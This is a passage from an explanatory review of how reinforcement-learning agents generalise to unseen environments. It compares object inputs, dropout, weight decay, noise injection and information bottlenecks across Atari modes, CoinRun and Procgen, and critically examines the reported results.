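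Mattes and colleagues trained WAVE on up to seven cubes and tested it on stacks three cubes high. The table gives the fraction of episodes in which a simulated gantry robot placed every cube. The "fixed input changes" version keeps the same adjustments to the skill's input throughout an episode.

| Number of cubes | WAVE | Fixed input changes | Skill alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
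| 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Success also depended on the shape of the structure. With thirty cubes, WAVE completed 90 per cent of straight lines but only 8 per cent of pyramids.

The fixed version is the most useful comparison because it learned the task at the trained counts but fell behind at new ones. Nine other baselines, including a transformer that receives all the cubes at once, failed even at the trained counts. As Mattes and colleagues acknowledge, their results therefore can't show how these methods would extrapolate if they had learned the task.

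Adjusting only the skill's inputs worked nearly as well as adjusting both inputs and outputs, with average success of 0.81 and 0.82, respectively. Adjusting only the outputs had stopped working by the time the scene contained ten cubes. Much of the original skill's failure therefore came from its inputs, and its learned movements remained useful in far more crowded scenes.

At high counts, the main problem is displacing cubes that are already in place. With thirty cubes, an attempt places its cube 75 per cent of the time but also displaces 0.64 finished cubes on average, for a net gain of 0.11 cubes. At that rate, placing all thirty takes roughly 30/0.11 ≈ 270 attempts. The 600-second time limit allows about 260 attempts at 2.3 seconds each, which fits a success rate of around half. Tripling the time limit raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.67.

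The paper's title probably claims too much, because the results also depend on the robot. With a simulated Panda arm and gripper, the success rate for stacking was 0.75 with six cubes and 0.37 with ten, while for walls it was only 0.05 with six. Mattes and colleagues suspect that the arm's larger body knocks neighbouring cubes away, and better inputs may not solve that problem. The method also needs a goal position for every cube, and the simulator supplied exact positions.

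### World models and the difference between learning faster and generalising

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so the agent can plan or practise without acting. Many experiments on object-based world models measure how fast the agent learns, although researchers often suggest that these models will improve generalisation. Vakhitov and colleagues' ObjectZero learned two robot tasks about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a similar system without objects. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) reports higher average scores early in training across eight tasks. Neither result shows how the agents would perform in settings they had not trained on.

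*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) tests a model called FIOC-WM in unseen settings. FIOC-WM finds objects with slot attention, separates their fixed attributes (such as colour) from changing ones (such as position), and predicts which objects will interact. When simulated kitchen tasks required new combinations of skills, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for DreamerV3, a world model that does not represent objects separately. But on a simpler pushing and switching task with new object attributes, TD-MPC2, which also does not represent objects separately, did best with 95 per cent, against 91 per cent for FIOC-WM.

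Feng and colleagues also removed parts of their system and tested it on Libero, a set of simulated household tasks. This makes it possible to distinguish better learning from better transfer.

| Version | Success on trained tasks | Success on new combinations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Fixed and changing attributes not separated | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| No model of which objects interact | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
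| No high-level policy to choose interactions | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Modelling the interactions raised success by 18 points on both the trained and the new tasks, so the gap between them stayed the same. The high-level policy narrowed that gap by five points, but it is a way of organising behaviour and does not depend only on having objects as input.

### Where object inputs did not help

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a winding river. One HackAtari version makes the river straight and constant in width. The pixel agent and the agent with object channels scored about the same on the standard game, but on this version the pixel agent's score fell by 15 per cent, from 7,849 to 6,689, while the other agent's fell by 63 per cent, from 7,954 to 2,932. The list of objects did not include the river. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents with object inputs had learned the river's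 course by playing, so they did badly when it changed.

A similar problem might affect Ms. Pac-Man, where the object inputs leave out the maze walls. In a maze from a later level, the score of Derstroff and colleagues' relative transformer fell from 2,449 to 214. The pixel agent's score also fell, from 3,907 to 466, even though its input included the walls, so the missing walls don't fully explain the transformer's drop. The transformer's average loss of 4 per cent on HackAtari doesn't reflect this drop because Derstroff and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the results.

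Labels can also lower an agent's score when a game is modified. When the enemies in Amidar became pigs that behaved the same way, the score with object channels dropped from 526 to 108, while the pixel agent's score barely changed. With a simpler mask that marks all objects alike, the score did not drop. Blüml and colleagues do not discuss this result, but one possible reason is that the extractor put the pigs in a channel the agent had never had to use.

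Blüml and colleagues found that none of the inputs they tried enabled agents to solve Freeway with parked cars. Scores ranged from 0 to 7.8, compared with more than 30 on the standard game. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned to rely on the cars' usual movements. Object channels remove misleading colours and backgrounds, but they show these movements as clearly as pixels do.

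## Dropout and weight decay tested on Atari game modes and CoinRun levels

Object inputs work only if someone lists the right objects, and in Riverraid the list left out the river. Dropout and weight decay need no such list because they contain no knowledge of the game. Two 2018 studies tested them on unseen environments. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN in one mode of an Atari game and tested it in another, while Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on one set of CoinRun levels and tested it on another. Both groups concluded that regularisation helps, although some of the gains are smaller than they first appear. Later researchers often reused their settings.

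### From one Atari mode to another

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default modes of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders. The agent acts on every fifth frame, so this amounted to 10 million decisions. They then tested it on nine other modes without further training. In Hero, the player searches a maze for a trapped miner, and the other modes start at harder levels. In Space Invaders, the shields may move, the player's ship may be wider and so easier to hit, or the aliens may stay hidden until a shot hits them.

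The regularised agents used dropout and weight decay together. The dropout probability was 0.05 in the three convolutional layers and 0.1 in the first fully connected layer, and the weight decay strength λ was 0.0001. Each number below is an average over five training runs. "One repeated action" is the best score a player can get by pressing the same control throughout the game. The last column is for DQN trained without regularisation for 50 million frames on the test mode itself.

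| Test mode | Plain DQN | Regularised DQN | One repeated action | Trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, faster traffic, collisions send the chicken to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 29.9 |
| Hero, from level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 75.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero, from level 10 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 326.1 |
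| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 192.6 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wide ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 180.9 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 174.6 | 518.0 |

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine modes. The two larger gains in Space Invaders are uncertain because scores varied widely between the regularised runs, with a standard deviation of 221 for moving shields and 258 for hidden aliens. With five runs per agent, the gain with hidden aliens could easily be chance, and the gain with moving shields is borderline.

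In Breakout, regularisation reduced the generalisation gap but lowered the agent's scores on both modes tested. The unregularised agent scored 72.5 on the default mode and 43.4 with hidden bricks, a gap of 29. The regularised agent scored 34.1 and 31.0, a gap of 3. It kept 91 per cent of its default score, compared with 60 per cent for the unregularised agent, but that default score was less than half as high. Slow learning explains part of the regularised agent's low scores. It reached 66.4 on the default mode after 100 million frames, but Farebrother and colleagues tested transfer only after 50 million.

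In the other games, regularisation also lowered the training score on the default mode, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway, from 9,034 to 6,506 in Hero and from 699 to 623 in Space Invaders. Farebrother and colleagues accept these lower scores because they care about performance on later tasks.

Testing the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames gave the clearest sign of overfitting. As plain DQN trained on the default mode, its scores in the two faster modes rose and then fell. With regularisation, the scores kept rising for most of the training. No other game showed such a clear rise and fall.

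In Hero, the plain agent could reach level 3 or 4 from the start of the game but scored very little in a mode that starts at level 5, which adds few new rules. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early levels. If so, dropout and weight decay did not prevent this, because the regularised agent scored only 116.8 in that mode, compared with 1,425.2 for an agent trained in it.

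More recent agents still have trouble with altered Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested several kinds of agent on 32 variations of 17 games, and scores fell on most of them.

### Walking straight up the road

In two Freeway modes, regularisation raised the agent's score from 0.2 to 5.8 and from 0.1 to 4.4, with standard deviations between runs of 3.5 and 2.3. Repeating the single best action scored about the same, 5.0 and 4.2, because a chicken that keeps walking up the screen will sometimes get across even if it ignores the traffic.

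This does not prove that the regularised agent ignored the traffic, because two different policies can have the same average score. It does mean that these two results are no evidence of an ability to dodge unfamiliar cars. Farebrother and colleagues noticed something similar with stronger dropout, where scores stayed flat in both training and testing. They suggest that the network may have learned to favour one action, or a fixed sequence of actions, whatever was on the screen. (The dropout rates they finally chose were the lowest they had tried.)

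Plain DQN did much worse than walking straight up, so it must have been stopping or stepping back when it saw the new traffic. Regularisation seems to have removed this habit, which is a real but modest benefit. Farebrother and colleagues also point out that the regularised agent beat DQN trained on the test mode itself in these two cases, but so did always walking straight up. Rewards in the faster modes are so rare that DQN hardly learned anything there from scratch.

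The third Freeway result is stronger. With cars that change speed, the regularised agent scored 20.6, compared with the 7.5 from repeating one action, so it must have been reacting to the traffic. The gain over plain DQN was also consistent, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0.

However, this mode helped determine the settings. Farebrother and colleagues tried five strengths of weight decay, five pairs of dropout rates and all 25 combinations, each with five runs on Freeway. They looked for settings that balanced the score on the default mode against scores on two unseen modes, "faster traffic" and "cars change speed". Both appear again in the table as tests. A setting chosen partly for its score on a test tends to look better on that test than on a new one.

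The other three games were not used to make this choice. Regularisation raised the score in four of their six modes and lowered it in the other two. The only sizeable gains were in two Space Invaders modes, and both are uncertain. In the mode with moving shields and a wide ship, both agents did worse than a player who repeats one action.

Farebrother and colleagues tested dropout and weight decay separately only in the Freeway sweep. Weight decay helped in faster traffic but did little when cars changed speed, while moderate dropout helped in both cases. Combining the two methods made training steadier, which is one reason the researchers used both in the other games.

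### Further training in the new mode

Farebrother and colleagues found much larger benefits when they let the agents keep learning in the new mode. They started from the weights learned in the default mode and trained for another 50 million frames, which is called fine-tuning. The table compares fine-tuning with training from random weights in the new mode.

| Mode | Plain, then fine-tuned | Regularised, then fine-tuned | From scratch, 50 million frames | From scratch, 100 million frames |
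|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Hero, from level 5 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 |
| Hero, from level 10 | 92.5 | 211.0 | 326.1 | 323.5 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 753.6 | 979.7 |

The agents trained with regularisation finished ahead of the plain ones in all nine modes. They had practised in the new mode for 50 million frames before the test, so this result does not show zero-shot generalisation. Before that practice, the two Hero agents had scored 116.8 and 82.1 from level 5. The eightfold difference between them appeared only during further training, so it shows how well each network could learn something new but is weak evidence of how well it would play a new mode without practice.

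The plain Hero agent's 496.7 is also well below the 1,425.2 of an agent trained from scratch with the same amount of practice in the mode. Its earlier training had made it worse at learning. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of decline plasticity loss, and weight decay was one of the methods that reduced it in their experiments. The regularised Hero agent may therefore have done better because its network could still change.

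Farebrother and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that regularisation makes the network learn more general features. To test which layers of the regularised network were worth keeping, they copied only some of them and gave the rest random weights. In Freeway with faster traffic, the score after fine-tuning was 0.7 when they copied just the convolutional layers, 4.9 when they also copied the first fully connected layer, and 25.4 when they copied every layer.

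If general visual features were responsible for the Freeway gain, copying the layers that detect them should have helped more. The last layer, which assigns a value to each action, may have carried over a preference for moving up. Farebrother and colleagues suggest this for the plain agent, because when rewards are very rare, an agent that already tends to go up will find them sooner. In Hero from level 10, however, copying only the convolutional layers gave 455.2, more than twice the score from copying the whole network.

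Pretraining also takes frames that could be used to train on the new mode. A Hero agent trained for all 100 million frames on the level 5 mode scored 5,026.8, higher than the regularised agent that split the same number of frames between two modes. Pretraining is useful mainly when one pretrained network is reused for several new modes.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

Researchers can vary the amount of training data much more freely in CoinRun than in an Atari game, which has only a few modes. Touching an obstacle ends the level, as does reaching the 1,000-step limit. The level generator first picks one of three difficulties, which affects the level's length, the height of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

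Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to their summary for OpenAI, so an agent with 500 levels plays each one roughly 5,000 times, while an agent with unlimited levels plays about two million levels once each. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by NatureCNN and by the deeper IMPALA network.

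| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, new | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
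| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels, a number far larger than earlier work on transfer in RL had used. The threshold depends on the network. At 4,000 levels, NatureCNN has a generalisation gap of 12 points, while IMPALA's is under 2. IMPALA does better on new levels after training on 2,000 levels than NatureCNN does after training on 16,000. But with only 100 training levels, the choice of network makes no difference.

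The scores at the top of the table are less impressive than they look. In *Rogue-Gym*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) tested a CoinRun policy that picks at random between moving right and jumping right, without using the screen. It finished about 62 per cent of levels, only about five percentage points below what an agent trained on 100 levels achieves on new ones.

Other games need more training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained an IMPALA network with a memory to navigate random mazes, seeing only the nearby cells. With 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.19 per cent in training and 87.49 per cent of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, the average training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then rose to 15.15 with 409,600. The rise contrasts with supervised learning, where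 training performance usually declines as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues think larger sets contain a better range of easy and hard levels, from which the agent learns skills that also help on the other training levels.

### Regularisers on 500 levels

To compare regularisers, Cobbe and colleagues trained the IMPALA network on a fixed set of 500 levels. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, since the agent without regularisation solves about 80 per cent of new levels and would solve 98 per cent with unlimited training levels. They published the results as plots without a table of values, so readers can rank the regularisers by effectiveness but cannot tell exactly how large each effect is.

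Weight decay and dropout both narrowed the generalisation gap. Dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents, which needed longer to converge, trained for 512 million steps rather than 256 million. The best weight decay strength was 0.0001, the same value Farebrother and colleagues chose, and the best dropout probability was 0.1. Cutout and batch normalisation each clearly improved performance on new levels.

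Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped the most, either by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by raising PPO's entropy bonus above its usual 0.01. The two methods helped about equally, and each helped more than weight decay, dropout, Cutout or batch normalisation.

Training length also differed in this part of the ranking. The agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps because they learned more slowly, while those with weight decay trained for 256 million. Longer training on the same 500 levels might help an agent or make it overfit more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training length from that of randomness.

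Randomness should still help in CoinRun, because an agent can memorise the moves for each training level. One random jump puts the character somewhere the memorised moves don't cover, so the agent has to respond to what is on the screen. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that already contain a lot of chance.

The Atari experiments partly fit this expectation. Farebrother and colleagues trained both the plain and regularised agents with "sticky actions", meaning that at each step the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. Plain DQN still failed in the new modes. Sticky actions discourage fixed sequences of moves, but the agent still doesn't encounter buses or faster cars during training.

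### Gains that overlap

Cobbe and colleagues also trained an agent with Cutout, batch normalisation and weight decay together. It did only slightly better on new levels than agents trained with only one of the three.

Suppose, for example, that the plain agent fails 20 of every 100 new levels, and that either Cutout or weight decay alone would let it pass six of those 20. Using both should let it pass 12 if the two methods help on different levels, but only six if they help on the same ones. The measured result was closer to the second case, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar causes of poor generalisation.

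In Bertran and colleagues' CoinRun results, adding weight decay to batch normalisation made almost no difference to scores on new levels, though adding Cutout as well helped.

The most obvious shared explanation is that all three methods reduce memorisation, since each should make it harder for an agent to recognise a level by its exact appearance.

Kanagawa and Kaneko's experiments suggest another possible link, the randomness of the learned policy. In their game, Rogue-Gym, the agent explores randomly generated dungeons to collect gold and find the stairs down. They trained PPO on ten dungeons and tested it on 1,000 others. The two agents that did best on new dungeons also had the most random policies. One used weight decay, and the other learned to reconstruct the screen from a compressed code. In the remaining agents, the policy became less random as the test score declined.

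This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' theory, in which an agent on an unfamiliar level should hedge by acting somewhat randomly. Weight decay might then help partly for the same reason an entropy bonus does. But randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because when Kanagawa and Kaneko increased the number of training dungeons, the weight decay and compressed-code agents remained about equally random while their scores on new dungeons differed considerably.

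The overlap might also come from the way Cobbe and colleagues combined the methods. They describe the experiment as brief, and a regularisation strength that works best alone may be too high alongside two other regularisers. They also had little success combining extra randomness with other methods, and could not explain why. In their summary for OpenAI, they list better ways of combining regularisers as a question for further research, and encourage other researchers to train on the same 500 levels so that scores on new levels are comparable.

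### Which results held up

Weight decay has the best record in later tests, though its benefit varies in size. In Rogue-Gym, with the same strength of 0.0001, it gave the highest score on new dungeons. Every agent except the weight-decay and compressed-code agents finished training with a lower test score than random play. But weight decay left most of the gap between scores on training and new dungeons, and Kanagawa and Kaneko still call the game an open challenge.

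In Rogue-Gym, batch normalisation lowered the score on new dungeons, the opposite of its effect in CoinRun. A bigger network also helped less than in CoinRun, with the IMPALA-style network scoring only slightly higher than the small one.

New levels in these tests look much like the old ones because they use the same artwork. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, changed the artwork instead. They trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then kept the layout and replaced the background. They used the dropout and weight decay strengths that Cobbe and colleagues had found best.

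| Method | Success with the trained background | Success with new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100% | 34.6% |
| Dropout | 100% | 25.3% |
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 34.1% |
| Batch normalisation | 93.3% | 31.5% |
| Cutout | 100% | 41.9% |
| Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 100% | 43.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100% | 78.1% |

None of the three standard regularisers helped. Dropout and batch normalisation appear to be worse than plain PPO, but their results varied by 12 to 13 points between runs, and there were only three runs of each. The last method passes most images through a small network layer whose weights change at random throughout training, which alters colours and textures while leaving the layout recognisable. It also trains the agent's network to respond similarly to the original and the altered image. (Later augmentation methods belong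 to the comparisons across all sixteen Procgen games.)

Weight decay failed here because training had only one background, and a network with small weights can depend on that background as easily as one with large weights.

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 500 training levels that used half of the available artwork and 1,000 new levels that used the other half. Agents trained with Cutout solved 39.8 per cent of the new levels, and those trained with Lee and colleagues' method solved 58.7 per cent. Both figures are below the 62 per cent that Kanagawa and Kaneko recorded for an agent that moved right regardless of what was on the screen. The two groups may not have used identical levels, but unfamiliar artwork can evidently make a trained agent do worse than one that ignores the screen.

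### Better learning or better generalisation

A regulariser may raise the test score simply by helping the agent learn. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, found evidence of this in nine tasks in which simulated bodies run, walk or stand up. They tested the agents in the training environments, so there was no generalisation gap to close. They used four training algorithms and counted a regulariser as helpful if its average score was more than one standard deviation above the unregularised average and passed a minimum level, and as harmful if it was more than one standard deviation below.

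| Regulariser | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 52.8% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.4% | 0% |
| Dropout | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Batch normalisation | 13.9% | 66.7% |

Weight decay helped in over half of the cases even though no test environment was new. Some of its benefit in CoinRun and Rogue-Gym may therefore be unrelated to memorised levels. The zeros in the last column depend on tuning, because Liu and colleagues first chose a suitable strength for each regulariser. They also applied the regularisers only to the policy network, because they found that regularising the value estimate usually did not help.

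Nearly all the harm from dropout and batch normalisation occurred with on-policy algorithms, such as PPO, which learn only from actions the current policy has just taken. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN, can also learn from older, stored experience. With the one off-policy algorithm in the study, dropout helped in five of nine tasks and batch normalisation in four. This may be why dropout looked more useful in Farebrother and colleagues' DQN experiments than in Cobbe and colleagues' PPO experiments, although the games also differed.

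A recent retest on CoinRun confirms that dropout and PPO work badly together, but finds that the problem can be fixed. In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) trained PPO agents on 500 levels of CoinRun and five other Procgen games, and tested them on 500 new levels of each. With a dropout probability of 0.1, the best value in the original sweep, agents generally did worse than agents without dropout. When the researchers switched dropout off for part of each round of updates, the agents did better than those without dropout on both training and new levels. The next section explains why.

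In the retest, Mohamad and colleagues trained their agents for only 25 million steps, a twentieth as many as Cobbe and colleagues used for their dropout agents, which put slow methods at a disadvantage. They also used a different network, starting from weights trained on photographs. They tried two schedules for switching dropout off and reported the better one. The original sweep tested weight decay as a treatment, but Mohamad and colleagues applied it at 0.0001 to all their Procgen agents, including the ones without dropout.

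PPO with batch normalisation struggled in CoinRun, Chaser and the Atari game Gravitar, but the same correction gave it the highest returns in all three. In most of the other games, ordinary batch normalisation already worked well and the correction changed little. Mohamad and colleagues argue that problems arise when the agent's experience changes quickly during training, which would explain why earlier papers disagreed about batch normalisation. But they reported scores on new Procgen levels only for dropout, so this experiment does not show how well the corrected batch normalisation generalises.

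Juliani and Ash's CoinRun experiments suggest a variant of weight decay. They trained PPO in ten rounds, with 100 levels in each. Between rounds they replaced the levels, added new ones to the old, or scrambled the positions of patches in the image. One of the most effective methods was a penalty that pulls the weights θ towards their random starting values θ₀, where ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero:

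α‖θ − θ₀‖²

Two other methods did about as well. One mixes a tiny amount of fresh random weights into the network after every update. The other, layer normalisation, rescales the values inside the network separately for each image, so it doesn't depend on the other images in the batch as batch normalisation does. In a simpler grid game, layer normalisation prevented the decline on training levels but had inconsistent effects on new ones. Adding either of the other two methods corrected the inconsistency.

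These scores are relative to the agent's own score after the first round, so they measure how well it keeps learning, not how many new levels it can solve. Juliani and Ash distinguish two ways a regulariser might help. It might reduce overfitting, in which better training performance comes at the expense of performance on new levels, or it might restore the network's ability to learn, which should improve both. The corrected dropout agents improved on both training and new levels, so by that standard much of their gain probably came from better learning.

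## Why injected noise harms a learning agent, and selective noise injection

Dropout adds noise to the network that chooses an RL agent's actions, so it also changes the data the agent learns from, whereas an image classifier's training set stays the same. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, suggest that this effect on the data is why noisy regularisers such as dropout and batch normalisation work less well in RL. Weight decay adds no noise, which may partly explain its better record.

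### Where the noise enters

PPO is an actor-critic algorithm: it trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic V, which estimates returns. Let π_old be the copy of the policy that collected the current batch of experience. Leaving out PPO's clipping, each update moves the weights along

∇J = E[ Σₜ (π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)) · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) ]

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The last bracket estimates the action's advantage, which is positive when the action turned out better than the critic predicted. The ratio corrects for changes in the policy since π_old chose the action.

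A classifier's gradient has only the ∇log term, and noise there regularises the network. In RL, noise also enters the other parts of the formula. Noise in π_old causes bad actions during data collection. One mistimed jump can end a CoinRun level before the agent reaches the rewards further along. Noise in the ratio of π to π_old makes the size of each update erratic, because the two policies may differ only in their noise. Noise in V makes the advantage unreliable and disturbs the critic's training, which uses the critic's own estimate for the next state.

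### One action under two dropout masks

Suppose three hidden units contribute 2, 1 and −1 to the score for "jump", and the probability of jumping is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Dropout switches off one unit while the agent acts and may switch off a different one during the update. The weights have not changed, so the ratio should be 1.

| Unit off while acting | Unit off while updating | Probability while acting | Probability while updating | Ratio |
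|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Third | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Third | First | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| First | Third | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.91 |

PPO usually clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. With a ratio of 1.91, a good jump drops out of the update, as if the policy had already moved far enough towards it, while a bad jump counts almost double. With a ratio of 0.52, a good jump counts about half and a bad one drops out.

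Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often changing the dropout mask changes the most likely action in a small untrained network. They passed the same state through the network twice with different masks. The most likely action differed 18 per cent of the time with a dropout probability of 0.1, and 60 per cent of the time with 0.5.

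### Selective noise injection

Igl and colleagues' remedy, selective noise injection (SNI), keeps the noise in the ∇log term, where it regularises the network, and removes it from most of the rest. The agent collects data with the noise suspended, and the critic always runs without noise. The policy update is then a mixture of two gradients:

G_SNI = λ·G(π̄_old, π̄, V̄) + (1 − λ)·G(π̄_old, π, V̄)

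G is the gradient above, and a bar marks a component with its noise suspended. Setting λ = 1 makes every update noise-free, while λ = 0.5 gives half the weight to a gradient that uses the noisy policy. Both gradients use the same data, so the agent needs no extra experience.

How to suspend the noise depends on the method. Batch normalisation can use its moving averages. For dropout, Igl and colleagues found that one random mask fixed for the whole batch worked better than no mask. The mask still changes between batches, so dropout has some effect even at λ = 1.

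They took this trick from the code behind Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments. Hausknecht and Wagener also found it there, and point out that it is missing from the CoinRun paper. So the original dropout sweep had already avoided much of the problem with the ratio. This may be why a dropout probability of 0.1 helped in that sweep but generally hurt in the 2026 retest, although the networks and training lengths also differed.

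### The information bottleneck actor-critic

Igl and colleagues combined SNI with a new regulariser, the information bottleneck actor-critic (IBAC). The network turns each observation s into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and the policy and critic see only the code. Training adds the penalty

β · KL[ p(z|s) ‖ N(0, 1) ]

to the usual losses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over observations, it is never less than the mutual information between code and observation, which is what a bottleneck limits. For one number in the code, it equals

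½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number in the code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the observation. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 is precise enough to be useful and incurs a penalty of 3.8. The coefficient β weights this penalty. If β is too low, the code can keep everything, and if it is too high, the code loses information the agent needs. When the agent acts, SNI replaces the random code with its mean. At λ = 1 the noise never enters the gradient, and the penalty effectively discourages large values of the mean, μ.

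Igl and colleagues expected compression to help most at the start of training. At that stage the agent has seen little beyond its starting positions, so many irrelevant details happen to coincide with reward, and its value estimates are still poor. They tested the idea on an artificial classification problem in which every training example contained two clues to the right class, but only one of them also worked in the test examples. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the one with the bottleneck relied more on the clue that worked in both sets, especially when examples were few. Dropout and weight decay had no comparable effect.

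### Multiroom and CoinRun

In Multiroom, a grid world, the agent has to open doors and walk through one, two or three rooms to a goal. Every episode has a new random layout, so there is no separate test set, and an agent that cannot generalise between layouts hardly learns. Over 30 training runs, IBAC with SNI solved 43 per cent of two-room layouts and 21 per cent of three-room layouts. Igl and colleagues report that all the other agents solved fewer than 3 per cent with two rooms and none with three. In single rooms, SNI slightly lowered the score, apparently because some randomness in the agent's movements helped.

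In the CoinRun experiment, Igl and colleagues trained agents on Cobbe and colleagues' 500 training levels and tested them only on new levels of the highest difficulty, with three runs per method. Every agent in the main comparison had weight decay and data augmentation. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the score on new levels. Batch normalisation lowered it most, although Cobbe and colleagues' best agent had combined it with weight decay and data augmentation. Only IBAC with SNI clearly improved on weight decay and augmentation alone. Igl and colleagues published these scores only as curves, so the sizes of the differences are approximate.

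SNI reduced the damage from dropout but did not make dropout worth using. In the appendix, plain dropout and SNI with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 all ended at about the same score, well below the agent without dropout. Preventing harm from noise is therefore not enough, because the noise also has to do something that weight decay and augmentation don't already do. IBAC worked better with λ = 0.5 than with λ = 1, so its noise did seem to help.

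The bottleneck also depended on the other regularisers. Without weight decay and augmentation, IBAC learned quickly, but its score on new levels fell as training continued. Igl and colleagues think it finds general features early but later overfits.

### IBAC on other games

In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) ran Igl and colleagues' code on all sixteen Procgen games. They did ten runs per game, using the settings that had worked best in CoinRun. The table gives the return on 200 training levels, then the return on new levels.

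| Game | PPO | IBAC with SNI |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.3 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 8.7 |
| BigFish | 8.9 → 4.0 | 19.1 → 0.8 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 → 24.7 | 26.7 → 4.9 |
| Leaper | 5.5 → 4.9 | 2.7 → 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 → 5.7 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| Heist | 7.1 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 9.8 |

IBAC with SNI averaged 102.9 per cent of PPO's return on new levels across all sixteen games, but only because its score on Heist was four times PPO's. On the other fifteen games, it averaged about four-fifths of PPO's return.

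The Heist score is also hard to believe. The same generator makes the training and test levels, so an agent shouldn't do twice as well on levels it never saw. Lee and colleagues' method, which Raileanu and colleagues also ran from its released code, shows the same odd pattern on Leaper, scoring 3.2 in training and 6.2 on new levels. This suggests that the training and test scores were measured differently, though Raileanu and colleagues don't discuss it. Their results also conflict with *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), which names LEEP as the only earlier method known to beat PPO on Maze and Heist. At most, this replication supports a small gain in CoinRun, the game on which Igl and colleagues had tuned their settings.

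### Bottlenecks when the physics changes

New CoinRun levels have the same physics as the old ones, but Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same penalty to prepare agents for changed physics. A strong penalty at the start of training can stop the agent from learning anything, so they began with β = 0 and raised it gradually. The agent first learns to do the task, then to do it with less and less information.

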